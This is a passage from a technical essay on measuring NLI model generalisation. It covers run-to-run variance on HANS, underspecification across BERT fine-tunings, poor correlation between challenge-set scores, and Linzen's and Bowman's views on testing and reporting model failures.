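Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two architectures once each to see which handles swaps better. If their scores vary as much between runs as BERT's, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 17 points, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or about 24 points. A 20-point gap between single runs is therefore weak evidence that the architectures differ.

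Averaging over $n$ runs of each architecture reduces the standard error of the difference to $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A standard calculation then gives the number of runs needed to detect a true difference of $\Delta$ points:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

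| True difference | Runs of each architecture, swaps ($\sigma = 17$) | Runs of each architecture, all overlap pairs ($\sigma = 12$) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12 | 6 |
| 10 points | 46 | 23 |
| 5 points | 182 | 91 |

These numbers are approximate. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but scores on swaps can't go below zero and average only 19. Another architecture may also vary more or less than BERT.

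Many published comparisons use far fewer runs. In *UNMASK*, for example, product of experts beat JTT by 20 points on non-entailed overlap pairs, but with three runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 12 points. Averages over all of HANS vary much less between runs. Their standard deviation was between one and three points in the comparisons of debiasing methods that reported it, so five or six runs were enough to establish gains of about eight points.

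It may seem odd that swap scores vary so much when HANS has 1,000 pairs of this kind. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a model gets pair $i$ right and 0 if not. Over repeated training runs, the variance of the accuracy on $N$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j)\Big].$$

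The first sum measures how much each answer varies on its own. The second measures how much answers vary together, and Zhou and colleagues found that it contributes far more on unstable test sets. All the swap pairs come from one template, so a copy that learns to reject one of them will probably reject hundreds. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard deviation around an average of 19% would be about 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation is 17 points, which is what a test with about five independent questions would produce. Generating more sentences from the same template would hardly reduce it.

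Models other than BERT have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues ran several models, including RoBERTa, ten times each, and scores on the same few test sets were unstable for nearly all of them. They recommend reporting both parts of the variance and building test sets with more varied language.

### Why equally accurate models differ

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new in-distribution examples. These models may behave very differently on other data, and the standard in-distribution test gives no reason to prefer one.

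They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help to predict the diagnosis in the training photographs, so the most accurate model for those photographs would use them, and every training run should produce the same defect.

BERT's errors on swaps look like underspecification. Copies with very different swap scores do about equally well on MNLI, because so few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap rule. Cues such as "sleeping" in SNLI's hypotheses are more like the ink marks, since a model that ignored them would probably lose accuracy on SNLI's own test. Passives fit neither description well. No copy learned to handle them, although doing so would hardly have lowered its MNLI score. The cause is more likely something the copies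 shared, such as their pretrained weights.

D'Amour and colleagues varied pretraining too. They pretrained the larger BERT five times with different random settings and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. The 100 resulting models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched test. The correlation between their rankings on MNLI and HANS was 0.07, so picking the model with the best MNLI score would hardly help to find one that does well on HANS.

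Their statistics imply that the choice of pretrained version accounted for about a sixth of the variance in HANS scores and roughly half the variance on the misspelling tests of Naik and colleagues. With only five versions, these shares are rough, but they suggest that fine-tuning one set of pretrained weights many times is not enough to compare architectures. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a single result on such a test describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method.

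Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among the 100 BERTs from *BERTs of a feather*. They took two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and built intermediate models with weights

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. If the intermediate models also do well on MNLI, the two copies have probably reached similar solutions. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them.

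The copies formed two clusters. The smaller one, with 12 copies, averaged 9.6% on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs, and the larger one averaged 30.1%. On MNLI, they averaged 83.9% and 84.4% respectively. Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller cluster as unaware of syntax. Scores within the larger cluster still had a standard deviation of 11 points, and cluster membership explains less than a third of the variation on overlap pairs.

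The copies in the smaller cluster tended to do better on the non-entailed constituent pairs. Across all 100 copies, those that did better on these pairs also tended to have lower accuracy on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these copies avoid the constituent shortcut only because they have not learned enough syntax to apply it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only checked for shared words would also label every constituent pair as entailed. Perhaps the copies were responding to single words such as "unless" or "probably", which are enough to identify many of the non-entailed pairs. If so, a higher score on this part of HANS can indicate that a model has learned less syntax.

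The clusters may be specific to BERT. RoBERTa did better on the overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. BERT models trained on Quora questions also formed two clusters, but the clusters' average F1 scores on PAWS were 43.6 and 42.4, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar sentences

Even when every copy of a model fails, the shortcut may not be the only cause. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) tests models fine-tuned on MNLI for the overlap shortcut, using both HANS and the MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on the MNLI pairs. The paper points out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs of probability, and that these may account for part of the lower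 accuracy on HANS.

However, the HANS and MNLI pairs are not quite comparable. In HANS, the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, while the MNLI group includes pairs in which the hypothesis has a word that is not in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues found BERT far more accurate on non-entailed pairs when the hypothesis had such a word. The 93.6% may therefore come largely from pairs on which the shortcut is weak.

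Unfamiliar grammar alone would not explain why BERT's errors on HANS go almost entirely in one direction, since a model that simply couldn't analyse the grammar should get some valid and some invalid pairs wrong. But the two explanations can be combined, as BERT may analyse a sentence properly when it can and rely on shared words when it can't. A low score doesn't distinguish this from applying the shortcut to every sentence, although the two behaviours would affect results on ordinary text differently, because difficult constructions are less common there.

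A model can score highly on templates by using shortcuts that the templates themselves introduce. In HANS's adverb pairs, a premise with "certainly" always entails the hypothesis and one with "probably" never does, so a model could pass by memorising which words go with which label. The quantities test in the inoculation experiments was a more extreme case.

A model is less likely to succeed by learning only a challenge set's templates if the set is linguistically varied, or if the model is also tested on examples built in another way. After McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on HANS-like examples, it partly succeeded on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, a sign that it had learned more than the templates. Experts create contrast sets by editing real examples instead of using templates, but this gives them less control over what each edit tests.

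### Does one test predict another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that pass HANS also do well on other unfamiliar inference data. They used two families of generative models, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested it on seven other datasets. They removed the neutral pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives average accuracy (%) over three runs for the largest model in each family, after training on 128 MNLI examples.

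| Test set | What it contains | OPT (30 billion) | OLMo2 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | the training source | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | pairs based on captions | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | school science | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| RTE | general inference | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | shortcuts based on shared words | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| ANLI | examples written to fool models | 53.0 | 68.3 |
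| PAWS | reordered sentences | 48.6 | 66.9 |

The two models are about equal on MNLI, but someone who tested only on SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises much better, and someone who tested only on PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues also asked whether a model that improves on one unfamiliar test during fine-tuning tends to improve on the others. A simple correlation would be misleading, because early in training a model is bad at everything and later it is better at most things. They therefore removed the effect of in-domain accuracy. They saved the model at many points $t$ during training and recorded its in-domain accuracy $s_t$ and its accuracy $s_t^{d}$ on each other dataset $d$. They then fitted a curve $f^{d}$ that predicts the second from the first, and calculated what was left over:

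$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t).$$

Suppose a saved version gets 80% on MNLI, and versions with this score usually get 56% on HANS and 60% on PAWS. If this version gets 59% on HANS and 58% on PAWS, its residuals are +3 and −2. The partial correlation is the correlation between the residuals for the two datasets. It is positive if versions that do better than expected on one dataset also tend to do so on the other.

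Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations between datasets. Two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations didn't become stronger in larger models. They conclude that claims about generalisation need several test sets.

Part of the inconsistency may be noise, because OPT scored close to chance on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS. The study also didn't test encoders or models trained on a full dataset, so we can't assume its correlations hold for BERT.

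Across the 100 BERT models of D'Amour and colleagues, HANS scores had correlations of −0.1 to 0.2 with scores on the stress tests of Naik and colleagues. Scores on similar stress tests correlated more strongly, at 0.4 to 0.5 for the two that add a meaningless phrase to the hypothesis. These results suggest that a score may carry over to a test with a similar construction, but that a model that does well on HANS is hardly more likely than the others to cope with misspellings or antonyms.

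### What to test, and how to report a failure

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020), who helped design HANS, argues that the field should rely much less on tests drawn from the same source as the training data. In his view, the model that scores highest on standard tests is the one that best captures the patterns of a particular dataset, whether or not those patterns belong to the task. He would add tests written by experts that define how a system ought to perform the task, rather than target the weaknesses of a particular model. He argues that nobody should fine-tune on these tests, because even a careful test is likely to contain accidental patterns that a model could learn.

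Linzen also wants separate scores for each linguistic phenomenon, since an average can hide the fact that a model handles one construction very well. He wants rankings to hold the amount of pretraining text constant, because otherwise they reflect differences in the amount of text as much as differences in model design. By his estimate, BERT learned from 3.3 billion words and T5 from about 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood.

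In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), who helped create SNLI and MNLI, objects that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 work on distractor sentences, which predates models like BERT and so did not test them. He criticises Linzen for citing that work to support a claim that the behaviour of "current deep learning systems" on unfamiliar data is unpredictable and unlike that of people.

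The criticism is partly fair. Linzen cites the HANS paper for the same claim, and that paper did test BERT, but stronger encoders were available by 2020. Bowman supports his case with AddSent scores, which rose from 39 F1 for the best 2017 system to 64 for BERT and 69 for XLNet. Two other papers report only 51 and 54 for BERT, so the size of the improvement is less certain than his figures suggest.

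Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. He points out that researchers usually make sure each new generation of models repeats the successes of the last, but rarely check whether it repeats the failures. The difference between generations can be large. On one test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, BERT scored slightly below chance and the later DeBERTa scored 96%.

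He is especially wary of tests like ANLI, whose writers kept only examples that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will score badly however capable they are. Careful people disagree about some labels, so the same method could even produce a set on which a careful person scores zero. This objection applies less to HANS, which targets three rules rather than one model's errors, than to AddSent, which counts each model's worst result.

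Bowman thinks exaggerating models' failures does practical harm. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is biased. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Given the 100-run study, it is just as important for reports of BERT's 0% on swapped subjects and objects to state how many copies the researchers trained.
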